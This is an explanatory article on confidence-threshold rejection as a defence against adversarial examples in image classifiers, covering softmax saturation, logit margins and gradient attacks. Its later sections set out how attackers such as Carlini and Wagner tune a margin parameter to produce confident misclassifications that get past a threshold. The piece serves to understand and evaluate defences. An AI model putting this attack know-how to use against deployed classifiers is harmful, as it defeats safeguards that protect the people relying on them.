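# Confidence-based rejection as a defence against adversarial examples, and why softmax probabilities are easy to manipulate

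## What does it mean to reject by confidence, and what would make it a defence?

Confidence-based rejection is a rule that lets a classifier withhold its answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malignant" for a scan. It also produces a number between 0 and 1, its confidence in that class. If the confidence is below a set threshold, the system gives no class, and a person or a slower procedure takes over the case. Researchers have also considered the rule as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. If attacked inputs came out with low confidence, a threshold would catch them with almost no extra work and no change to the network.

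Confidence-based rejection is much older than its use against adversarial examples. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory to two papers by Chow, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The second relates the share of inputs a system rejects to the share it gets wrong. To derive what is now called Chow's rule, suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of λ, between 0 and 1. Answering with a class whose probability is p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is better whenever p is below 1 − λ. This argument requires p to be the true probability of the class given the input, but a neural network only estimates that probability, and an attacker can manipulate the estimate.

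### From an image to an answer

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. It turns them into ten raw scores, one per class, which the field calls logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into numbers that read as probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

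pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. Say that a picture of a frog gets a logit of 6 for frog, 4 for cat, 2 for deer and 0 for each of the other seven classes. The exponentials come to about 403, 55 and 7, plus 1 for each of the seven, which makes 472 in all. Frog therefore gets 403/472, or 85%, and cat gets 12%. The largest softmax probability, here 85%, is the confidence. Another measure of how clearly one class leads is the logit margin, the logit of that class minus the largest logit among the others, which for frog is 2.

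With a threshold τ of 80% the system answers "frog". With τ at 90% it outputs ⊥, the symbol for a rejection. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, write the rule in just this form. Calling the combined system g:

g(x) = the class with the largest pᵢ(x), if that probability is at least τ; otherwise g(x) = ⊥

Raising τ generally lets fewer errors through but rejects more correct answers, and no value of τ suits every use. One way to choose τ is to limit in advance the share of correct answers it may reject. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, set τ to reject at most 1% of the clean (unaltered) images that the network classifies correctly. With 1,000 such images sorted by confidence, τ can be at most the eleventh-lowest value.

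Low confidence can have different causes. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, following Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues' 2021 survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Novelty rejection concerns inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity rejection concerns inputs that could plausibly belong to more than one class. These often lie close to a decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the leading class changes. On the boundary itself, two classes tie for first place, so neither can have a probability above 50%, and this was the source of much of the hope that rejection could work as a defence.

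### How well confidence sorts ordinary mistakes

The rule works fairly well on inputs that nobody has tampered with. The standard evidence comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They ran trained networks on test images and compared the confidence of right and wrong answers. Their main measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold moves. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

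| Test set | Error rate | AUROC | Mean confidence of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

The last column shows that wrong answers on CIFAR-10 have an average confidence of 80%, so confidence shouldn't be read as the chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the inflated values to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax. A threshold can still work, because right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones and a threshold depends only on that ordering. Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same pattern when they fed random noise to the digit classifier. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, but confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

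The pattern held outside images, with an AUROC of 82% for judging whether film reviews were positive and 96% for tagging parts of speech in newspaper text. When errors are rare, many of the flagged answers can still be correct despite a high AUROC. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used low confidence to find wrong CIFAR-10 answers, the area under the precision-recall curve was 43%. This means roughly that fewer than half of the flagged images were errors, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Picking images at random would have given 5%.

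Ten years later, this simple score is still a strong baseline. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested it on three image networks and found average AUROCs between 83% and 85% across 77 kinds of shifted data, such as blurred photographs and drawings. None of the four other logit-based scores they compared did better on any of the three networks. These tests did not involve an attacker, and Shin and Kim leave adversarial settings to future work.

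### Attackers, budgets and what an attacker knows

An attacker starts with a clean image x that the network correctly assigns to its class y, and looks for an altered image x′, close to x, that the network assigns to some other class. Closeness is usually measured by a norm of the difference between the two images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give the three in common use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the images, treated as points in a space that has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

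A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and the attacker may shift each of the 3,072 values by up to eight steps. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that a good classifier should ignore very small shifts because digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255, so a difference below that precision cannot carry information about the class. The budgets used in practice are somewhat larger, allowing changes that an image file can record but that still leave a picture of a frog looking like a frog.

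The budget limits how an attacker can change the image but not what the attacker knows, which matters at least as much for a rejection rule. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the network alone and doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detection scheme and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and all its parameters. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, including its rejection rule.

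Knowing about a confidence threshold changes the attacker's goal. Stutz and colleagues compare the usual attack, which minimizes the probability of the true class, with their adaptive attack, which maximizes the probability of some wrong class. These goals are equivalent with two classes, but with ten, an attack might push the true class, "frog", down to 1% and leave the other nine at 11% each. That is a clear success by the usual standard, but the threshold rejects the input because no class has a high probability.

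### Why the rule looked promising

In the earlier example, the frog image has logits of 6 for frog and 4 for cat. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence and only wants a wrong class can stop as soon as the cat logit is higher, say at 5.1 against 4.9 with the other logits unchanged. The softmax then gives cat 52%, and a threshold of 80% rejects the image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) argue in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that attacks that stop at a probability of around 50% are often easy to tell from clean images, because clean images tend to score well above that.

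Wu and colleagues give a more principled reason to hope that rejection by confidence could work. Their argument assumes that the natural images of each class lie on or near their own thin surface in the space of all possible images, and that these surfaces are separated by gaps. An ideal network would have high confidence near the surfaces and low confidence in the gaps. An attacker limited to small changes could push an image off its own surface but not as far as another, so the network would have low confidence on the altered image.

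At least one kind of network behaves a little like this. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a radial basis function network, which gives a high score only to inputs near certain centre points, and fooled it on 55.4% of MNIST digits. Its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits, so almost any threshold would have separated the two. But such networks generalise poorly, and in the same paper a more conventional network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was about 87%, and the wrong classes got an average probability of 96.6%. The attack was not designed to beat a threshold. It took a single step of fixed size in a damaging direction, which evidently carried most images well past the boundary. The 50% argument therefore applies to attacks that stop early, as some attack programs do, but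 not to adversarial examples in general.

Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that softmax measures "can be gamed", but argued that gaming them makes an attack harder. To estimate how much harder, they attacked CIFAR-10 images twice, first without restriction and then requiring the softmax output to be about as far from uniform as that of a typical clean image, within one standard deviation. The extra condition cut the success rate from 100% to 83% and raised the L2 size of the change from 0.43 to 1.38. The L∞ size, which is the largest change to any pixel, rose much less, from 0.081 to 0.103. Their argument is more modest than the 50% argument, and better. They accept that confident adversarial examples exist, and hope that finding them requires larger changes than the attacker is allowed to make. Whether it does depends on ε, the norm and how well the attack minimises the change, and a single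 early attack doesn't settle the question.

### What a defence has to achieve

To count as a defence, a system that rejects by confidence must accept nearly all clean inputs and classify them correctly, or it is of little use. For a given input, it must also be true that no change within the perturbation budget can lead the system to accept a wrong answer. A wrong answer below the confidence threshold does not count as a failure, because the system rejects it.

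Wu and colleagues turn the second condition into a definition. A network meets it if at most a share q of inputs drawn at random from the data have any point within distance δ that the network assigns to a wrong class with a probability of at least p. This differs from the results on ordinary mistakes because a single such point is enough for an input to count against the network. An AUROC of 93% means that the right answer has the higher confidence in 93 out of 100 random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which is an average over inputs that turned up by chance. An attacker searches for errors instead of drawing at random. If an image has a million harmless alterations within the budget and one that yields a confident error, the average over alterations is almost perfect, but the defence fails on that image. Computing an AUROC on attacked images does not solve this, because the figure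 then describes only the alterations that one particular attack found.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, puts both conditions into one measure. He states it as an error rate, the robust risk with detection; one minus that rate is robust accuracy with detection. It is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly when clean, and for which it either rejects or correctly classifies every allowed alteration. In symbols, for an input x with true class y and a distance d:

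robust accuracy with detection at ε = Pr [ g(x) = y, and g(x′) ∈ {y, ⊥} for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 clean test images right, but its confidence is below τ on 10 of those, which leaves 940. If an attacker can find a wrong answer above τ for 340 of the 940, 600 remain, so robust accuracy with detection is at most 60%.

The requirement g(x) = y prevents a system from scoring well by rejecting everything. Such a system never gives a wrong answer, and its error rate among accepted inputs is undefined, but it scores zero here because rejecting a clean input counts as a failure. A system that never rejects gets its ordinary robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed change. The definition is generous in giving full credit to a system that accepts the exact clean image and rejects every slight alteration of it, including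 harmless ones that a camera or file format might introduce.

The figure in the example is "at most" 60% because the definition covers every x′ within the budget, and nobody can try them all on a 3,072-dimensional image. A successful attack proves that an image is not safe, so testing by attack can lower the estimate. It can never confirm the estimate, because a failed attack may have missed an x′ that would have worked.

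## Why is a softmax probability so easy to move?

Most of the sensitivity of a softmax probability arises before the softmax, where the network turns pixels into logits, so replacing softmax with a gentler function would leave most of it in place. The exponential in softmax does contribute, because it turns fairly modest logit differences into very high probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel blame it for inflated confidence and argue that it also lets small additions to the logits change the output substantially.

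### Logit differences and odds

Dividing the softmax formula for class i by the formula for class j cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves the odds between the two classes:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

Only the difference between the two logits matters here. Each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, as Gao and Pavel (2017) note in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*. With two classes, the probability of the leading class depends on the logit margin m alone:

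p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

With more classes, the same margin gives a lower confidence, because the extra classes also receive some of the probability. For a given margin, confidence is lowest when all the other classes tie for second place.

| Logit margin | Odds of first class over second | Confidence with two classes | Lowest possible confidence with ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 10% |
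| 2.2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 4.6 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 92% |
| 6.9 | 999 to 1 | 99.9% | 99% |

If a two-class network is 99% confident in the right answer, an attacker who only wants a wrong answer has to lower the logit margin by slightly more than 4.6. If the system rejects everything below 99%, the attacker has to move the margin from 4.6 in favour of the right class to 4.6 in favour of the wrong one, a change of about 9.2, or twice as much. Raising the threshold further achieves much less, because each additional nine, from 99% to 99.9% or from 99.9% to 99.99%, adds only another 2.3. Because softmax is exponential, a threshold that sounds very strict corresponds to only a moderate margin.

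A swing of 9.2 in the logits is still not small, and softmax does not magnify small changes. Its Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each probability responds to each logit, and the norm of that matrix is the largest factor by which softmax can stretch a small change. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that this norm never exceeds 1/2 when changes are measured in L2, L∞ or any other Lp norm, and that no smaller bound holds. Many earlier papers had assumed a bound of 1. For L∞, the result means that if no logit moves by more than 0.1, no probability can move by more than 5 percentage points. With two classes, the worst case is a tie, where raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 moves the probabilities from 50% each to 55% and 45%. At 99% confidence, a change of the same size lowers the leading class's probability only to 98.8%.

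Hendrycks and Gimpel's explanation is therefore right about the odds and about logit changes of several units. It does not explain why an attacker can produce changes that large with an alteration that people barely notice.

### How small pixel changes add up

Suppose that the margin between "frog" and "cat" were simply a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 pixel values, plus a constant. The attacker may change each value by up to 8/255. To lower the margin as far as possible, the attacker darkens every value with a positive weight and brightens every value with a negative one, so that all the changes push the same way. If the weights have an average absolute size of 0.1, the total shift is

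3,072 × 8/255 × 0.1 ≈ 9.6

which is more than the 9.2 needed to turn a 99% frog into a 99% cat. Each pixel value contributes only about 0.003. (Values already near 0 or 1 can't move the full distance in one direction, so a real image would give slightly less.) The general formula, the number of inputs times the budget times the average absolute weight, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who used it to argue that a model needs no exotic behaviour to have adversarial examples. It only needs enough inputs.

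The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. Suppose the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether each pixel value went up or down by 8/255. Most of the contributions would cancel, and if every weight had a size of 0.1, the typical shift would be about 0.17 instead of 9.6. A shift of 0.17 would move a confidence of 99% only to about 98.8% or 99.2%. A classifier's confidence can therefore be steady under random noise and still be easy to change with an attack of the same size.

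The weight of 0.1 is only an illustration, and it is too large for an untrained network. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that engineers normally start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√n for n inputs. The shift then grows with √n, rather than with n as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted. For 3,072 inputs, 1/√n is 0.018, so the shift would be about 1.7. This would lower a confidence of 99% to about 95%, and the network would still be confident in its original class.

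Training makes the probability even easier to move. In a deep network, the gradient plays the role of the weights, giving the rate at which an output changes with each pixel value. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied the gradient of the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. They found that networks with larger average gradients were more vulnerable, in a nearly one-to-one relationship. They also found that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could still improve accuracy on new images, but severely damaged robustness, because the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients.

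Evidence is mixed on whether the argument about weighted sums applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found some support for it by moving a handwritten 4 step by step along one attack direction. The ten logits rose and fell in long, nearly straight segments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the strict version of the argument, in which a single weighted sum explains an attack. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and behave as a single linear function inside each, so under the strict version the original image and the attacked one should share a region. The two images lay in different regions, and the path towards the attacked image crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

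That rules out using one set of weights for the whole path. It matters less for the idea that small contributions add up, which only requires the margin to keep falling as the image moves from region to region. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient at the starting image closely predicted the damage from attacks, which suggests that the bends are mostly gentle. Still, the 9.6 is not an estimate for any particular network.

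### Large margins that give no protection

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) tested an idea similar to the hypothesis that larger margins make a network safer because an attacker has to overturn them. They trained ResNet-18 networks, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Some had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of its training images.

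| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Logit margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 0% | Large |
| Adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% | Small, many near zero and few above 5 |

A margin is informative only relative to how far an attacker can shift it. The networks with large margins got every image wrong under attack, evidently because the attacks could shift those margins by more than their size. Within the adversarially trained networks, the images with the largest margins were much more likely to still be classified correctly under attack.

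An experiment by Seguin and colleagues suggests that smaller logits alone don't make a network robust. They trained new networks, on clean images only, to copy the logits of an adversarially trained network, and the copies kept 30.4% accuracy under attack. They then trained networks on hybrid targets, which used the same logit values but assigned them to classes in the order an ordinary network ranked them. These networks classified 87.9% of clean images correctly but none under attack. Both sets of networks were trained to produce logits of the same sizes, so the sizes can't have been what made the first set robust.

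### When confidence reaches 100%

Softmax does have a flaw of its own, called saturation, at the top of its range. In exact arithmetic the probability never reaches 1, but in the usual 32-bit format a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin is above about 17. Beyond that point, confidence contains no information about how much larger the margin is.

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) show how much can disappear this way in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*. They started with a photograph of an arctic fox that a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes recognised with 99% confidence. They then made three altered versions, all of which the network classified as "radio" with a confidence of 1.

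| Image | Confidence | Largest logit | Second-largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (arctic fox) | 0.99 | about 20 | about 5 |
| First altered version (radio) | 1 | about 100 | about 10 |
| Second altered version (radio) | 1 | about 500 | about 12 |
| Third altered version (radio) | 1 | about 4,000 | about 40 |

Among unaltered images in the ImageNet validation set, the largest logit was about 52, and the largest for "radio" was about 23. A system based only on confidence would accept all three altered images at any threshold, even though their logits were far outside the natural range.

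Softmax can also lose information without any rounding, because it ignores the general level of the logits. Ozbulak and colleagues exploited this by altering a photograph of an apple to raise the logits of two wrong classes together until both were above 520. Since the two logits were almost equal, the confidence was only 57%, compared with 95% for the original photograph. A threshold would reject the altered image, but only because its output looks like that of an ordinary ambiguous picture.

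Their proposal is to use the logits as a first line of defence, and a check for absurdly large values would catch these examples. But they deliberately pushed the logits up, and their only limit on the alteration was that pixel values stay valid. An attacker who wants 99% confidence on a ten-class problem needs a logit margin of between 4.6 and 6.8. Genuine images often reach that margin, so detectors that use logits need to look for something subtler than large values. Saturation also hinders attackers, because it flattens the gradient that many attacks follow.

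### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such networks are very common, and they have the linear regions described above. Within a region, the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row of weights per class. If V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes.

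The proof multiplies x by an increasing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line can't re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Because no two rows of V are the same, one class almost always has the highest rate. Its logit's lead over each of the others then grows without limit, so by the odds formula its probability approaches 1.

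The condition is weak. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, and if a region did violate it, only the inputs in that region would be exceptions.

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature rescaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before softmax. It doesn't help here, because it only slows the growth in confidence. With T = 10, the margin grows a tenth as fast, so the attacker has to multiply the input by roughly ten times as much, but confidence still approaches 100%. For the same reason, no rejection threshold below 100% can exclude these inputs.

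The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values stop at 1, and under a budget of 8/255 an attacker can brighten a picture with near-white areas by only about 3%, so the theorem does not prove that confident adversarial examples exist close to a given photograph. However, the overconfidence it describes also occurs within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. After they clipped the pixel values back to the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of its noise images, and the digit network did so for 98.7%.

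### Would a different output function help?

For a trained network with two classes, replacing softmax does not make a confidence threshold a better defence. Confidence always rises with the absolute margin m, so a 90% threshold is equivalent to requiring a margin of at least 2.2. A function that approaches 1 much more slowly, such as 1/2 + arctan(m)/π, gives 86% at that margin. An 86% threshold on this function therefore accepts the same inputs as a 90% threshold on softmax, and the attacker's task is unchanged. With more than two classes, scores can differ in how they weigh the losing classes, so they may accept somewhat different images.

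The best case against softmax avoids this objection by using the level of the logits as well as their differences. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami (2019) write that softmax is "certain almost everywhere in logit space". It gives two classes similar probabilities only in a thin band where their logits are nearly equal. They propose passing each logit separately through the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and then dividing by the total. Suppose the right class has a logit of 6 and the wrong one −6, and an attacker raises the wrong one to 10 without changing the other. Softmax gives the wrong class 98%. Under the logistic scheme, both classes score almost 1 before the division, so each ends up with about 50%, and a threshold rejects the image. To get a confident mistake, the attacker also has to lower the right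 class's logit.

This argument about logits is sound, and replacing softmax with the logistic scheme does seem to help with random noise. In Verma and Swami's tests, the change raised the share of noise images whose highest probability stayed below 90% from 27% to 68% for a digit classifier, and from 40% to 49% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar with separate logistic outputs. Their digit classifier gave some digit more than 50% probability on 68% of noise images, down from 98%.

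Changing only the output function did little to stop attacks in Verma and Swami's experiments on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a standard gradient attack fell from 7% to 6%. Under a second attack it rose from 8% to 14%, which is still too low to count as a defence. It appears that an attacker who can move one logit a long way can usually do the same to a second.

Verma and Swami's full system did far better at first. It gave each class a long binary code, chosen so that the codes differed in many places, and used several separately trained networks to produce the bits. They reported 57% accuracy under attack for one version, compared with 47% for an adversarially trained network. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) brought the accuracy below 5% with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They did this after removing a numerically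 unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials that had interfered with the original attack. Their attack didn't require the wrong answers to be confident, so the result doesn't show how many of them a confidence threshold would have caught.

Softmax could also do harm during training, and changing the output afterwards would not undo it. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the right class's softmax probability. This loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by pushing the margins higher. Pang and colleagues replaced this loss in their defence. They trained a network to place each image near a fixed centre point for its class, and the system chose the class with the nearest centre. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by moving images directly towards the centre of a wrong class, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial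 Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences.

The clearest evidence on softmax comes from networks that keep it but give it different logits. Hein and colleagues prove a second theorem, about radial basis function networks, which had very low confidence when fooled. Far from the training examples, all the logits of these networks are close to zero, so the same softmax, exponential included, gives every class about the same probability. However, the networks' poor accuracy is hard to improve. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep versions, every model with enough of this behaviour to resist attacks had a high error rate even on its own training images.

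## How do gradient attacks use the logits?

An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how to change every pixel value at once, using the same calculation that trains the network. A training program scores each answer with a loss, which is high when the answer is bad, and works out how a small change to each weight would alter that loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and works out the same thing for each pixel value. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the right class's softmax probability:

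L = −log p_y

where y is the right class. The frog image, with 85% on frog, has a loss of 0.16. If an attacker pushed frog down to 10%, the loss would rise to 2.3.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To compute it, the attacker runs the image forward through the network, then applies the chain rule backwards from the loss to the logits to the pixels. One pass in each direction gives all 3,072 entries.

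### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack adds the full budget ε to every pixel value with a positive entry in the gradient and subtracts ε from every one with a negative entry, regardless of the entry's size. If the model is a single weighted sum of the pixels, no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

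In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so a direction that works at the start may stop working partway. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss here. After each step, the projection Π brings the image back within the budget. For an L∞ budget, this only means clipping each pixel value. If a value starts at 100/255, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 3/255, three upward steps would take it to 109/255, and the projection would return it to 108/255. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and repeat the attack from several such points.

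This kind of search could get stuck at a poor solution. To see how often it does, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find much better points. Their results are good evidence about gradient attacks when the computer can calculate the loss's gradient accurately, but softmax can make that impossible.

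### What comes back through the softmax

Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first term changes only with the right class's logit, at a rate of −1. The second changes with each logit zᵢ at a rate of exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is simply pᵢ. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for every other:

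∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every other class i

For the frog image this gives −0.146 for frog, +0.116 for cat, +0.016 for deer and +0.002 for each of the other seven. To raise the loss, the attacker should lower the frog logit and raise the others, mostly cat. The chain rule then carries this back to the pixels:

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

Each ∇ₓzᵢ describes how one logit changes with the pixels, and depends only on the layers before the softmax. The softmax and the loss determine only the weight of each gradient in the sum.

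An attacker could also try to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class t directly. Differentiating p_t = exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) with respect to its own logit gives

∂p_t/∂z_t = p_t − p_t² = p_t(1 − p_t)

This is largest, at 1/4, when the probability is 50%, and close to zero near 0% and 100%.

Both sets of weights nearly vanish when the network is confidently right. With p_y near 1 and every other probability near 0, each weight in the cross-entropy gradient is near 0, and so is p_t(1 − p_t). In a two-class network, a logit margin of 4.6 reduces both to about 0.01, and a margin of 13.9 reduces them to about a millionth. The logit gradients ∇ₓzᵢ may still be large.

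A tiny gradient doesn't necessarily stop an attack that uses only signs, since dividing every entry by a million doesn't change their signs. Saturation can stop it, however. Once p_y rounds to 1, p_y − 1 is exactly 0, which removes the correct class from the sum. Beyond a margin of about 100, the other probabilities round to 0 as well. The gradient and its sign are then 0, so the image doesn't change and the attack fails.

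An attacker can instead minimise the cross-entropy towards a chosen target, −log p_t. The loss's gradient with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely. The logarithm cancels the flatness of the softmax when p_t is near 0, but not when it is near 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes how the gradient fades once the target has a large lead, which hinders an attacker who wants to keep increasing that lead.

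### Seven objectives compared

The choice of loss was largely a matter of habit until Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested the alternatives. Their attacker picks a target class t and looks for the smallest change δ that produces it, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is an objective that should be zero or less exactly when the network outputs the target class, and the constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change. They compared seven choices of f on 1,000 attacks against a digit classifier.

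| What the objective uses | Success, random target | Success, hardest target | Mean L2 change, random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 4.35 |
| A logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 100% | 3.58 |
| Target's probability against the best other (two versions) | 44% | 17–18% | – |
| Target's probability against 50% | 55% | 24% | – |
| Target's logit against the best other (two versions) | 100% | 100% | 3.47–3.53 |

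The table leaves out the mean change for the objectives that often failed, because that mean would cover only the easier images. All three objectives built on plain probabilities failed on many images, while both logit objectives always succeeded. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but it needed changes about 25% larger than those the best logit objective needed. The gap between the two logarithmic objectives is harder to interpret, because the paper's printed formula for the second takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

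To explain the failures, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example. The target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so the class's probability followed an S-shaped logistic curve. For example, in a two-class network, the target's logit might start 14 below the other class's and close the gap at a steady rate.

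| Share of the path covered | Target's logit minus the other | Target's probability | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | 0.00008% | 0.0000008 |
| One half | −7 | 0.09% | 0.0009 |
| Three quarters | −3.5 | 2.9% | 0.03 |
| All | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |

At the midpoint between the original image and the adversarial example, the target class's logit has made half of its total change, but its probability has barely changed. Carlini and Wagner found an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ (one millionth) around the original image and 2⁻¹ (one half) at the closest adversarial example.

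No single value of c works at both ends of such a path. At the start, the gradient is so small that c has to be around a million for the image to move at all. Near the adversarial example, the gradient is about half a million times larger, so with the same c it far outweighs the distance term, and the search moves quickly without keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ with the objective that compares the target's probability with 50%, and needed 10⁶ on average. A logit objective has a fairly steady gradient, so one moderate constant can work for the whole search.

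They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. As the formula above shows, targeted cross-entropy has a large gradient at the start, and it never failed in their table. The comparison is strong evidence against using plain probabilities but weaker evidence against cross-entropy, where it mainly concerns how small a change the attack can find.

### Setting the confidence of the mistake

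Carlini and Wagner's final attack uses the logit margin, with one addition:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠t zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The first part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while another class leads, zero at a tie, and negative once the target is ahead. κ (kappa) sets how far ahead the target should get. With κ = 0, the objective stops falling at a tie, so the attacker gets a misclassification with barely any margin. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target's logit leads every other class's by 5.

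If one class's logit exceeds each of the others by at least κ, its softmax confidence is at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−κ)), where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, κ = 4.4 is enough for 90% confidence, 6.8 for 99% and 9.2 for 99.9%. An attacker who knows the rejection threshold can therefore calculate a κ that exceeds it. Whether the attacker can reach that κ within the perturbation budget depends on the network. The attacker can also maximise confidence within the budget instead of stopping at a chosen κ.

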